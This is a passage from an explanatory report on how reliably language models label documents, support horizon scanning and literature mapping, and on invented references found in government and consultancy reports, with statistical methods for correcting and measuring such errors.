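This method works less well when incidents are rare. The earlier news model, for example, had 98% specificity. If people labelled 1,000 random events out of a very large number, their labels alone would put the share of real incidents at 1.0%, give or take 0.6 percentage points. Adding the model in this simple way would widen the margin to 0.9 points, because its false alarms vary more from sample to sample than the rare incidents do.

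A later version of the method, PPI++, reduces this problem by giving the model's labels less weight when they are less helpful. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Free Lunch* that it can still do worse than human labels alone. For data with a bell-shaped distribution, it helps only if the correlation between model and human labels is at least 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. That means a correlation of at least about 0.35 with ten labels but only 0.10 with 100, which a decent model should easily reach.

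Design-based supervised learning, from Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, applies a similar idea to questions such as whether severe incidents are more common in one country than in another. Experts label a sample, and a statistical model learns to predict their labels from the language model's labels and other information about each document. Each document then gets a corrected label. If no expert read it, the corrected label is just the prediction. If an expert did, it is:

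corrected label = prediction + (expert label − prediction) / probability of sampling the document

Individual corrected labels can fall well outside the range 0 to 1. Suppose a report is severe, so its true label is 1, but the prediction is 0.2, and experts read one report in ten, chosen at random. If they read this one, its corrected label is 0.2 + 0.8/0.1, or 8.2. If they don't, it is 0.2. With a one in ten chance of 8.2 and a nine in ten chance of 0.2, the average is 1. If the report is not severe, its corrected label is −1.8 if experts read it and 0.2 if they don't, which average out to 0 with the same chances. The average is right however poor the prediction is, but a better prediction makes the corrected labels vary less.

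The main requirement is that researchers know each document's probability of being selected for human labelling, which can differ between documents but must be above zero. For AI incidents, a team could have people read every flagged event and one in fifty of the rejected ones. It couldn't have them read only the flagged events, because rejected events would then have no chance of selection. The basic version of prediction-powered inference requires the human-labelled items and the rest to come from the same population, though Angelopoulos and colleagues extend it to some cases where the populations differ. Both methods assume that the human labels are correct.

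In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time, even though the labels were 90% accurate. They also tested a correction method, design-based supervised learning, on real datasets, using 100 expert labels each. On a dataset about misinformation, the uncorrected model was off by 9 percentage points, and its intervals almost never contained the true value. Design-based supervised learning removed the bias, and its intervals contained the true value 96% of the time.

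The gain over using the expert labels alone was much smaller. The typical error fell from 5.0 points to 4.3 on the misinformation data, and from 5.0 to 4.9 on a toxic-language dataset. The language model was weak by current standards, so a newer one should do better. Researchers may also gain a little by keeping the model's probabilities for each category instead of only its top choice, as *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found.

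### How much the choice of model and prompt matters

*Large Language Model Hacking* tested how often researchers would reach wrong conclusions if they took the much easier route of picking a good model, writing a careful prompt and skipping the correction. The study repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science datasets, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. It used 18 models with five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels.

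The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model labels showed a statistically significant difference that the human labels did not, missed one that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction. The best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%, averaging the error rates for hypotheses with and without a real difference. Random labels would have done so about 53% of the time.

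A researcher free to pick any of these models and prompts could invent, hide or reverse a difference. In 68% of the cases with a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt reversed it.

The 31% figure is probably too high for current practice. The best-known model in the study was GPT-4o, which is now old. The study also counted any change across the usual threshold for statistical significance as an error, and a borderline result can cross that threshold after a trivial change in the data. But the study removed texts on which the human labellers disagreed, which made the task easier.

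For incident charts, errors in the size of a difference may matter more. Even when GPT-4o's labels produced a significant difference in the right direction, its size was off by about 40% on average. High agreement between human labellers didn't predict which tasks were safe.

Later work found the same problem with newer models. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, had eight models rescore pupils' essays from a randomised trial of a literacy programme. The programme's effect was 0.44 using the original human scores, but between 0.19 and 0.35 using the models' scores. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not give the estimate closest to 0.44. In a second study, on how Russian state television assigns credit and blame for economic news, using some models reversed the original finding.

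A simulation by Yang and Wang shows how a more accurate model can give a worse estimate. The true effect of the treatment was 1.0. Labels that were 85% accurate, with random errors, gave an estimate of 0.62. Labels that were about 94% accurate gave 0.37 when most of the errors were missed cases in the treated group, and 1.43 when most were in the other group. If the two groups were incidents from 2024 and 2025, either model could produce a badly wrong trend.

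Changing only the prompt can also change a simple count. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a model labelled 37.1% of texts about abortion as "against" when the prompt emphasised safety, and 53.9% when it asked for step-by-step reasoning. The share in the human labels was 67.5%. Comparing the two results would have revealed a problem, but averaging them would have given 45.5%, still far below the correct figure.

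The 2025 study also tested 21 ways of using human labels to reduce these errors. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the false positive rate was about 10%. Mixing human and model labels without a correction gave a rate of 30% to 40%. Corrections such as design-based supervised learning also reduced false positives, but they missed many more real differences than the uncorrected mixture. With 1,000 human labels, the best approach on average was to discard the model's labels.

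This is much less encouraging than Ludwig and colleagues' idea of model labels as amplifiers. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) is more positive, finding that both correction methods could beat the same number of expert labels used alone, especially with larger datasets. But design-based supervised learning did worse than the expert labels on one misinformation dataset, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

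The gain seems to depend on the task, and researchers can't be sure of it in advance. But anyone who has collected a random gold set can calculate the human-only estimate without any more labelling. It would make sense to publish that estimate next to the corrected one, because a large gap between the two would be a warning.

### When the correction fails

Error rates can change after someone has measured them. *QuantiBias* (2026), a study of bias in compressed language models, used Gemini to grade answers. When Gemini regraded some of them a day later, it changed its label for 24 of the 75 answers it had originally put in the "endorse" category, even though the researchers had changed nothing. Claude regraded the same answers and moved none out of that category.

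*Who Drifted* (2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of items with human labels and regularly running the model on them. Since the items never change, any shift in the scores must come from the model. This is inexpensive, and every project that publishes a running count could do it. But it doesn't detect changes in the news. Suppose reporters start mentioning AI in more unrelated stories, and the example model's specificity falls from 0.98 to 0.975. An analyst who still uses 0.98 will get a corrected count of 15 incidents per 1,000 events when the true number is 10. Detecting the change requires a new random sample.

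The same problem arises when one set of error rates is used for two groups. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) corrected an AI judge's grades to compare two other models. On biology questions, one judge's recall plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 for the first model's answers and 0.38 for the second's. The correction divides by this figure, and dividing by 0.09 makes any mistake in the correction about eleven times larger. In one biology comparison, using the same error rates for both models produced a confident answer in the wrong direction. A chart that combines two labelling methods, as the OECD monitor's may still do, needs separate error rates for each.

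The sample also has to be random, or at least drawn with known selection probabilities. If a gold set is built from clear examples of each category, or from entries that somebody has complained about, its error rates describe only those items, not the whole collection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes this point about harmful posts on online platforms. If the model makes more mistakes on widely viewed posts, a convenience sample will give the wrong correction for a statistic that counts views. Researchers can deliberately include more of the rare or difficult cases, but they have to record each item's selection probability when they draw the sample.

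Wrong gold labels are harder to fix. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated two human coders who tended to make mistakes on the same difficult items, and used the coders' majority label as the gold standard. In 1,000 runs of each scenario, the 95% intervals for the relationship they were estimating never contained the true value. When they estimated a simple share, the coders' errors mostly cancelled out, but the intervals still contained the true value only 43% to 82% of the time.

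Their solution is to have an expert review a random part of the human sample. The expert can concentrate on items where the coders disagreed but must also check some where they agreed, because coders can agree on a wrong label. The expert's labels correct the coders', and the corrected human labels then correct the model's. This brought the intervals' coverage back to between 94% and 96%.

Chew and Williams suggest that coders label 10% to 20% of a collection and that an expert reviews 10% to 25% of those items. For the MIT tracker's 1,600 incidents, the coders would label 160 to 320 and the expert would review 16 to 80. The simulated collection had 50,000 items, so a much smaller archive would probably need higher percentages. Labelling and reviewing these samples would still be far less work than checking every label.

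Even this assumes that the expert can find the right answer in the text. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) points out that a text may not contain the information a definition requires. If an article about a scam doesn't explain how the scammer made the pictures, an expert can't tell from it whether AI was involved. Correction also can't settle which definition to use, so the AI Incident Database and the OECD could both correct their counts perfectly and still disagree about the failed scam in Miaoli.

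## What automated horizon scans and literature maps find and miss

Automated scans can give analysts a far more useful reading list than a search by hand, but hardly anyone has measured what they miss. Correcting for labelling errors requires a sample of the items the model rejected, and most published accounts of automated scans don't mention one. Even such a sample wouldn't reveal developments that never entered the system. The few tests of recall suggest that software does worst on vague signals of distant developments, which horizon scans are often meant to find.

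### Where items drop out

Suppose an official wants early signs that criminals are using AI to imitate voices. She chooses sources, such as news sites and research databases, and writes search queries. Software collects the results and removes duplicates and anything that breaks a rule, such as a cut-off date. It then groups similar items, ranks them by likely relevance and passes the top ones to a language model to summarise.

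The Innovation Observatory at Newcastle University, which scans for new health technologies, built a tool called SCANAR to handle the early steps of scanning news. *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence* (Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. An analyst uploads a list of queries, and SCANAR sends each one to Google News, which returns at most 100 articles per query. SCANAR ranks the articles first by how high Google placed them, then by how many queries found them. An unusual story that matches only one query and appears on Google's ninth page will therefore end up near the bottom.

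Omissions get harder to notice at each step. SCANAR saves every article it retrieves, so an analyst can go back to one she skipped. But it has no record of articles beyond the first 100 for a query, or of those in local newspapers that Google News doesn't cover. Someone who reads only the final summary can't tell whether nothing happened or the search missed something.

Losses also compound from step to step, as they do in incident databases, so testing any single step overstates how well the whole scan works.

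A literature map can lose papers in the same way during search and screening. Software then extracts details from each paper, such as its research question, and labels the paper. A mislabelled paper stays in the database but is missing from its proper category, so readers may mistake a labelling error for a gap in the research.

### Results from British government departments

The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) looks for new science that could matter to defence. Its analysts used to read up to 800 articles a month, and only about 1% gave them something they could act on. The Analysis Function's *Innovative Horizon Scanning Identifies the Science and Technology of the Future*, a case study for government analysts, reports that an automated pipeline now sorts over 300,000 articles a month and that the hit rate has risen to as much as 40%.

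A hit rate measures precision, and the case study gives neither recall nor the number of articles the analysts now read. Suppose they still read 800 and find 320 useful, a 40% hit rate. If 1% of all 300,000 articles were useful, there would be 3,000, and the analysts would be finding 11% of them. If the share were 0.2%, there would be 600, and they would be finding 53%. Either way, 320 would be far more than the eight useful articles a month they found before, but an official who wants to know whether Dstl would spot a particular threat needs to know whether 11% or 53% is closer to the truth.

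Much of the pipeline relies on methods older than today's language models. Topic modelling, which groups texts by the words they tend to share, sorts millions of papers into 1,000 topics and 50,000 sub-topics. Another step searches for papers with few links to others, because these may be new or disruptive. The system also filters articles by date and by more than 200 key phrases, and language models assess documents against a range of criteria. The case study doesn't compare results with and without the language models, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from them. The search for weakly linked papers should help find unfamiliar ideas, but the key phrases probably make them harder to find, because somebody has to think of a phrase before the system can filter for it.

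Older methods have trouble when the vocabulary changes. The Government Office for Science's *Automating Horizon Scanning using Artificial intelligence (AI)* describes software that looks for new terms in large amounts of text, but gives no results. *Detecting Emerging Technologies and their Evolution using Deep Learning* (2022) tested such a method on hypersonic technology. The method identified many important technologies early and others very late. The term "glider" appeared as a strong signal only in the third period studied, although boost-glide missiles had been in development since the early 2000s. One possible reason is that the evidence was split between separate words, such as "boost" and "glide". Another is that sources were missing. A language model would probably recognise that different phrases describe the same weapon, but it couldn't make up for missing sources.

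The Department for Business and Trade has built a prototype for rapid evidence assessments, which are quick reviews of research for policy teams. A user enters a question and a date range. A language model suggests themes, and the tool searches databases such as OpenAlex (a large open index of research) and returns a table of recommended papers. According to the department's *Transforming Rapid Evidence Assessments with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the tool removes any paper that lacks a title or abstract. Users can't tell how many papers were removed unless the table includes that number.

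The evidence for the prototype is praise from its testers, one of whom said it "provides a solid evidence base within minutes". Testers can judge whether the recommended papers are relevant, but only those who already know the literature can tell whether important papers are missing, and they have less need for the tool. The department could test for omissions by running the tool on questions that specialists have already reviewed by hand and counting how many of the papers in those reviews it finds.

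### A test of labels that people will search by

The same department did measure accuracy in another project, which prepares regulatory documents for a searchable database. Two people and a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, separately filled in details for 604 documents, and an archivist marked each answer right or wrong. The Department for Business and Trade's *Regulatory Language Processor* (2026) gives these results:

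| Detail | First person correct | Second person correct | Model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sector | 99% | 87% | 96% |
| Description | 58% | 92% | 95% |
| Geographical coverage | 99% | 100% | 85% |
| Regulatory topics | 86% | 21% | 82% |
| Date valid | 73% | 20% | 74% |
| Audience | 99% | 91% | 45% |
| Document type | 100% | 100% | 35% |

The department concludes that the model is about as accurate as a person, partly because a statistical test found no significant differences among the model and the two people on any detail. The result for document type can't be right, because the test results list a difference of zero between the model and each person when the scores are 65 percentage points apart. That gap is far above the test's threshold of about five points.

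The model's low scores were partly due to its instructions and to strict marking. The instructions didn't list the permitted document types, and adding the list raised accuracy to 70% in a later sample. The archivist also marked audience strictly, rejecting "businesses" where a person had written "Companies storing oil". The second person had no background in regulation, which probably explains the scores of 20% and 21%, but the department says contractors like this would do the work. People took over five minutes per document on average, while the model took 20 seconds or less for most documents. The project dates from 2024, and a current model would very likely do better.

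Businesses will use the labels to filter the database, so if the model labels a piece of guidance as something else, a business that filters for guidance won't see it. The department can measure how often this happens because it has the full list of documents. It plans to have people check about 400 out of every 30,000, which is enough to estimate an error rate to within about five percentage points. It also had Llama check the answers, but Llama rated 99% of its own document-type labels correct, and the department doesn't recommend using this check in place of random samples.

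### What foresight practitioners report

The World Economic Forum and OECD's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025) presents a survey of 167 people in 55 countries who work in foresight, the study of possible futures to inform decisions. About two-thirds used AI in their work. Of these, 69% used it to analyse or group trends, 63% to develop scenarios and 60% (fewer than 70 people) for horizon scanning.

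Respondents most often mentioned saving time as a benefit (39%). The report estimates that AI speeds up simple research tasks by about 10% to 15%. The most common worry, at 30%, was that the output was unreliable, shallow or unoriginal. Another 10% raised bias and limited data, including dependence on English-language, Western and historical sources. Some respondents thought AI handles low-probability signals poorly because it builds on existing knowledge.

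The respondents came from networks connected with the World Economic Forum, the OECD and the Dubai Future Foundation, and the report gives no response rate, so they may not be typical. Among people who had used AI for foresight, 43% called it essential or highly useful, compared with 16% of those who hadn't. The report takes this as a sign that experience makes people value AI more. An equally plausible explanation is that people who thought AI was useless stopped using it or never started.

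More importantly, a survey can't measure recall, because practitioners who know whether a tool saved them time still can't report a signal that both they and the tool missed.

### How much screening misses

The best evidence on recall comes from the Innovation Observatory's second tool, AIDOC, which helps analysts decide what to read first. An analyst marks a few relevant records, and AIDOC uses embeddings to move similar ones to the top. The analyst reads and marks some more, and AIDOC reorders the rest. In another version, a language model also accepts or rejects each record. Accepting a record adds 1 to its similarity score, which otherwise runs from 0 to 1, so a relevant record that the model wrongly rejects can rank below every record it accepted.

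Schmidt and colleagues replayed 12 finished horizon scans, using the original analysts' decisions to determine which records were relevant. On average, the version of the tool with a language model would have shown an analyst 86% of the relevant records halfway through the reading and 96% three quarters of the way through, compared with 50% and 75% if the records were in random order. The team's averages are slightly higher because they include four collections from systematic reviews, in which the tool found all the relevant records by halfway.

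Two of the scans were difficult, which the averages do not show. In one, on trials of medicines for rare diseases, AIDOC did no better than random order. The analysts had needed information from outside the records to make their decisions, and reordering the records could not supply it.

The other was a scan of news about quantum technology, which is closer to what governments want from horizon scanning. Without a language model, AIDOC had again found only about half of the relevant articles by halfway down the list. With one, it had found 88%, but the last relevant article was still 95% of the way down. When Schmidt and colleagues removed 86 of the 254 relevant articles, mainly those about distant or speculative uses, the share found by halfway rose to 96%, so the tool's mistakes were concentrated among the early, weak signals.

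High recall is also easier to achieve in a finished scan than in a live one. With hindsight, analysts could have skipped about half of the reading and still found 95% of the relevant records. During a scan, nobody knows how many relevant records are left. Schmidt and colleagues tested a statistical rule that estimates this number from how often relevant records have been turning up. The rule met the 95% target but saved only 20% of the reading. That smaller saving seems reasonable because the rule tells analysts when to stop.

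These figures cover only screening, so they don't account for articles that Google News never returned. A single analyst made each decision, so any signal the analyst overlooked counts as irrelevant, and ranking it low improves the tool's score. Schmidt and colleagues know of no guidelines that set a minimum recall for horizon scans, and they point out that nobody knows how much is lost through the shortcuts taken in manual scans.

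Reordering records is safer than rejecting them, because the analyst can keep reading down the list. O'Keefe's *Building Automation and AI into Horizon Scanning at the NIHR Innovation Observatory* describes RevU, another of the observatory's tools, in which a language model screens trial records and papers automatically and people can override its decisions. The option to override protects recall only if someone checks the records the model rejected.

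### Measuring recall without a complete list

Calculating recall requires knowing how many relevant items exist. A review of trials of one drug at least has a definite target, whereas a horizon scan is meant to find developments that may matter in ten years, which nobody can list today.

One substitute is to test systems on the past. In *BackTrend*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) chose 25 AI research topics that were well established by 2024, such as large language models. They searched papers from 2019 to 2023 for ideas that had started small and grown. An idea counted only if its frequency in 2024 was at least 1.2 times its earlier peak. They measured the 2024 frequency by citations to the early papers, because researchers often rename an idea as it matures. Two researchers checked the 125 candidates that passed and kept 66.

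Seven AI systems received each topic and had to name at least ten early signals from evidence available before 2024. The best, DeepSeek-R1, covered 18.5% of the 66 signals with its top ten answers, averaged across topics. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced, covered 14.4%. Many answers were about the right field but too broad, or described a related problem. One system's coverage rose from 7% with no searches to 18% with up to eight rounds of searching, then fell to 10% with no limit.

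The test was too easy in some ways. It told the models which topics would become important, which a real horizon scanner wouldn't know. The larger models had also been trained on text from after 2023, so they may have been recalling what happened instead of predicting it.

But the list of 66 is incomplete. Two people reviewed 100 answers that matched nothing on it. One judged 57% of them to be plausible signals, and the other 49%, so the systems' precision is higher than the share of answers that matched the list. Their coverage of the listed signals is still poor, although a strict matching rule lowered it.

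A test on past developments has another weakness for policy, because it includes only ideas that went on to succeed. A danger that officials spotted early and prevented might never have become prominent enough to make the list.

Another substitute is a parallel human scan, in which people search the same period without seeing the system's results. If they find 30 signals and the system found 18 of them, its recall against their list is 60%. The team can then trace each of the 12 misses to a missing source, a filter or a low ranking. The people will miss signals too, so their list is an imperfect benchmark. The comparison works better if they use different sources from the system, such as interviews with researchers.

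The overlap between two independent scans can also give an estimate of what both missed. Suppose scan A finds 40 signals, scan B finds 50, and 20 appear in both. B found half of A's signals. If B was equally likely to find every signal, whether or not A had found it, then B found about half of all signals, so there are about 100 in total:

estimated total = (signals in A × signals in B) / signals in both

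The two scans together found 70 different signals, so about 30 remain.

Scans are rarely independent in this way, because the same signals tend to be easy for every scan to find. Suppose there are 200 signals, 100 in prominent English-language sources and 100 elsewhere. Each scan finds 60% of the first group and 5% of the second, or 65 signals. About 36 appear in both scans, so the formula gives a total of about 117. Each scan then seems to have a recall of 56%, when the true figure is 33%. Two scans that use the same search engine or language model could easily lead to this kind of overestimate. Low overlap is more informative, since it usually means that both scans missed a lot.

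### Maps of AI research and regulation

Several groups have mapped the research and rules on AI itself, and have checked their maps to very different degrees. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* labels more than 1,000 laws, standards and similar documents by the risks they cover. The documents come from a collection kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the researchers compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label the rest. A larger validation study is still under way, and the researchers use spot-checks in the meantime.

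One of the map's main findings is known to be unreliable. CSET lists "governance failure" first among the risks that the documents cover most, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative warns in a note on the map that the model applies this category too poorly for the finding to be usable. The model may have assigned the category to documents that merely discuss governance. The Initiative's *Risk Subdomain* page still lists governance failure among the most-covered risks. A policymaker who relied on that list might conclude that lawmakers already pay plenty of attention to the problem.

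In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities to look for neglected topics. They used a keyword search and then an OpenAI model to narrow these down to 1,178 on safety and reliability, which a model sorted into eight categories based on their titles and abstracts. They report no human check of these labels. They conclude that only 4% of the companies' papers, and 6% of the universities', deal with high-risk areas such as medicine, misinformation and persuasion.

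Strauss and colleagues say in a footnote that the dataset seems to lack OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions with human feedback, which has about 13,000 citations. Adding it would raise OpenAI's citation total by 73%. The omission doesn't undermine the team's claim that companies dominate the field, since it makes OpenAI look less influential than it is. But the team could notice the omission only because the paper is famous, and an obscure paper on a neglected risk could be missing without anyone noticing.

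In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, GPT-4o suggested categories for papers, and the researchers reviewed them and changed them where necessary. A reader later pointed out that the map had missed some Google DeepMind papers on how models work internally. The review couldn't have revealed this because it covered only papers already on the map. Anyone building a map could check for such gaps before publishing it by asking specialists for 20 or 30 papers that belong on it and counting how many are there.

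Starting from a complete list also avoids the search problem, because no paper on the list can be missed through a badly chosen query. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. A language model read the titles and abstracts and labelled 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety papers. Their share rose from 0.3% to 8.3% over the period. The model may still have mislabelled papers, and some of the rise could come from researchers using the language of safety for similar work as the term became popular.

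Safety and reliability papers make up 12% of the total in Strauss and colleagues' map. The map uses a broad definition that includes bias, privacy and security, and it draws its papers from different sources. Neither share is wrong, but a minister who asked how much AI research is about safety could get either answer.

### English, prominent sources and familiar words

A keyword search can easily suggest a gap in research when its keywords have simply missed the relevant papers. Strauss and colleagues identified medical papers with terms such as "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so a paper about patients or diagnosis that used none of these would not count. Their terms for behavioural risks include "sycophancy", "addictive" and "persuasion". They found no papers on the risks of people forming relationships with chatbots, but a study of loneliness and AI companions might not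 contain any of those words. A language model that read every abstract would depend less on exact wording.

Fixed categories can also hide papers. Strauss and colleagues allowed one label per paper, and some research on flattering or persuasive chatbots was filed under "alignment" instead of the category for risks after release. The team noticed this and counted those papers separately.

An institution's prominence also affects whether literature maps include its work. OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic when Strauss and colleagues built their dataset, so they collected the papers from the company's website. Researchers are unlikely to do the same for a small university in Kenya. Hospitals or researchers in other countries may be closely studying a topic that appears neglected at 11 famous institutions.

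The Emerging Technology Observatory, a CSET project, finds AI safety papers with an older kind of machine learning. Its *How we define AI safety* describes rules, many based on keywords, that suggest whether a paper is relevant. Staff kept the rules with a precision of at least 74%, used them to label a large set of papers, trained a classifier on the results and tested it on a separate set. A precise rule can still miss most of the relevant papers, particularly those with unusual vocabulary, and the classifier learned from what the rules found. The Observatory then ran the classifier only on articles in English.

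Comparisons between countries need particular care. CSET's *Identifying AI Research* tested four methods of finding AI papers and showed that the choice affects which papers are counted. A classifier trained on experts' labels did much better than the alternatives, so CSET recommends it for English text, but for Chinese text it recommends keyword search. If keywords miss more papers than the classifier, a chart comparing American and Chinese research will make China's share look too small.

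The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the documents behind the AI Governance Map are mostly American, in English and from the federal government. The map therefore can't show that governments in general neglect the risks it finds least covered, such as the concentration of power. Language models can now read Chinese, Arabic and Portuguese, although Popchanovska and colleagues found that extraction errors were concentrated in articles not written in English. The greater obstacle to including documents from other countries is that someone has to collect them first.

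## Invented sources, and whether restricting a model to supplied text prevents them

An invented paper should be easier to catch than one a scan has missed, because readers have a reference to look up and won't find the paper. Even so, official bodies have published invented references in documents on cybersecurity, children's health and AI, and outsiders usually found them only after publication.

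One remedy is a context constraint, an instruction or technical limit meant to make a model use only the text it is given. The strictest constraints make it impossible for a model to cite a paper that doesn't exist, but even these don't stop it from misreporting a real one.

### Official documents with references that don't exist

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published two reports in October and November 2025 that contained fabricated sources. Researchers at Westfälische Hochschule, a German university of applied sciences, became suspicious when they found some passages unconvincing and many links didn't work. In one report, 26 of the 492 footnotes were wrong, according to heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, which draws on an investigation by the magazine Der Spiegel.

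A dead link proves little by itself, since websites often move their pages. But one of the broken links, supposedly to a Microsoft page about a Russian hacking group, contained the name APT29, and Microsoft calls that group Midnight Blizzard. A language model generating a plausible address could easily have included "APT29", while someone copying the address from Microsoft's site probably would not have.

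ENISA admitted "deficiencies", blamed human error and told Der Spiegel that it had allowed AI to make minor editorial revisions. Its account doesn't explain how minor revisions could produce sources that never existed.

The October report, *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025), now ends with a change log. Its two entries, for December 2025 and January 2026, contain only the words "References edited", so a reader can't tell which footnotes changed or why. This matters for AI policy because the report's summary includes the claim that AI-supported phishing reportedly made up more than 80% of observed social engineering worldwide by early 2025. If the log listed the changed footnotes, an official could check whether that figure had ever depended on one of them.

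The White House had a similar problem in May 2025 with its assessment of children's health, known as the MAHA report. The Washington Post found that at least 21 of the 522 scientific footnotes in the first version linked to dead pages, according to HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared for Now* (2026). Several of the cited studies did not exist. In dozens of footnotes, the Post also found a marker that George describes as a sign that OpenAI's software generated the citation. The marker is the strongest evidence of AI use in any of these cases, because a person would have no reason to type it, but it doesn't show that a particular footnote is false, since the software can also attach it to a real paper. The White House press secretary blamed "formatting issues", and the government posted a corrected version.

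South Africa's government withdrew its draft national AI policy after journalists found that at least six of its 67 academic citations were fabricated. Invented papers are what one would expect from unchecked language model output, but they don't by themselves prove that anyone used a model.

The best-documented case ended up in court. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) funds local programmes to prevent teenage pregnancy, and in June 2026 it began requiring every grantee to teach "body literacy", roughly an understanding of how a healthy body works. By law, three quarters of the money must go to copying programmes that rigorous evaluation has proven effective. HHS therefore needed evidence that body literacy works, and its funding notices included seven footnotes on the subject.

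Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the local governments and organisations that sued, looked up all seven articles. According to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), two appeared to be completely made up. Three more named real authors, but the journals had never published the articles. Those authors had published work with similar titles elsewhere, and it didn't support the department's claims. For example, HHS had cited a study of infection rates among adults with multiple partners as evidence about teenagers' decisions. Talmor did not challenge the remaining two.

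In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), the judge called references of this kind "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He inferred this from the pattern of errors, and HHS did not respond to the Washington Post's request for comment. The accompanying *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) bars HHS from carrying out the 2026 policy until the court decides the case. Beyond the problems with the footnotes, the judge found the changes "likely arbitrary and capricious" because the government had not offered enough evidence for them.

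By the time of the ruling, HHS had already cut tens of millions of dollars in grants to some grantees, and the court declined to restore the money, according to NOTUS's *Judge Blocks Trump’s Abstinence-Only Overhaul of Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program*. George worries that officials will act on a false claim before anyone corrects it. In this case the correction came fairly quickly, five weeks after the lawsuit began, but it did not undo the cuts.

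Consultancies have the same problem. In *A major KPMG report on AI*, Hale (2026) reported in June that KPMG's report was full of AI hallucinations, citing GPTZero's warning about invented references. GPTZero sells software for detecting AI-written text, so it benefits from such discoveries. That is no reason to dismiss this one, but the public evidence is thinner than for HHS, where a named person described each reference under oath. Looking up the references would show whether the sources exist, but not how they got into the report.

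The error rates for these documents aren't comparable because they measure different errors. ENISA's 5% counts wrong footnotes, the White House's 4% counts dead links, and South Africa's 9% is a minimum for fabricated papers. People also examined some of these documents because something already looked wrong, so the rates can't show how common the problem is in official reports generally.

### How common invented references are

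*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided that selection problem by checking 111 million references in 2.5 million research papers. The papers came from PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical articles, and from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post work before peer review.

Software extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in two large indexes of research. It found a good match for 95.1% of the references. Most of the rest were real sources that lacked a good match because they were non-academic, such as web pages, or because the software had extracted their titles badly. After GPT-4o mini helped remove the non-academic items and repair the titles, 1.54% still had no match. The team then searched for these in Google Scholar.

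Even the references that remained unmatched after every step could have been ordinary mistakes, since researchers were garbling titles and citing obscure journals long before ChatGPT. The share of unmatched references had been fairly stable until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treated that share as the normal error rate and counted only the excess above it. They did not try to decide whether any individual reference was invented.

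Suppose 1% of an archive's references had no match before 2023 and 1.4% have no match now. Out of a million new references, 14,000 would have no match. Ordinary errors would account for 10,000 of these, leaving an estimated 4,000 invented references, but this calculation can't show which ones are invented.

By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN, which covers the social sciences and law. That came to about 12,700 invented references in a single month, nearly two thirds of them in PubMed Central. The team estimates a total of 146,932 for the whole of 2025. This figure is less precise than it looks, because the data end in August and the estimate assumes the trends continued until December.

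The method assumes that the rate of ordinary errors hasn't changed. If it had risen from 1% to 1.1% in the example, perhaps because researchers had started citing more obscure sources, the estimate would fall from 4,000 to 3,000. But it's hard to think of another cause that fits as well as language models, because the excess was larger in papers whose wording suggested AI assistance and tended to be larger in arXiv subfields with higher estimated AI use (a correlation of 0.44). Zhao and colleagues think the true total is probably higher than their estimate, because their search allowed for small differences in titles and didn't check the rest of each reference for mistakes.

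Journal publication doesn't remove most invented references. The team followed 2,241 bioRxiv papers with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Most of the affected papers contain only a small proportion of invented references among real ones, so readers can't protect themselves by avoiding a few terrible papers. In recent papers on SSRN, which is probably the archive closest to policy research, about two in every 100 references are invented.

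The rate was still rising in August 2025, long after chatbots had gained web search. More people may have been using chatbots for more of their references, and an invented reference reaches an archive only if the author fails to check it, so the rise doesn't show that models were getting worse at citing.

### What each constraint rules out

A language model writes a reference as it writes any other text, by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece. It can therefore combine a real author, a plausible title and a suitable journal into a reference to an article that doesn't exist. Zhao and colleagues report that when researchers asked models for references in experiments from 2023 to 2025, the share that were invented ranged from 19.9% to 91.4%.

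The simplest constraint is an instruction in the prompt to use only the attached documents. This usually makes invented sources less likely, because the model is now continuing a text that includes real sources and an instruction to stick to them. But the model can still produce any reference it could have produced before.

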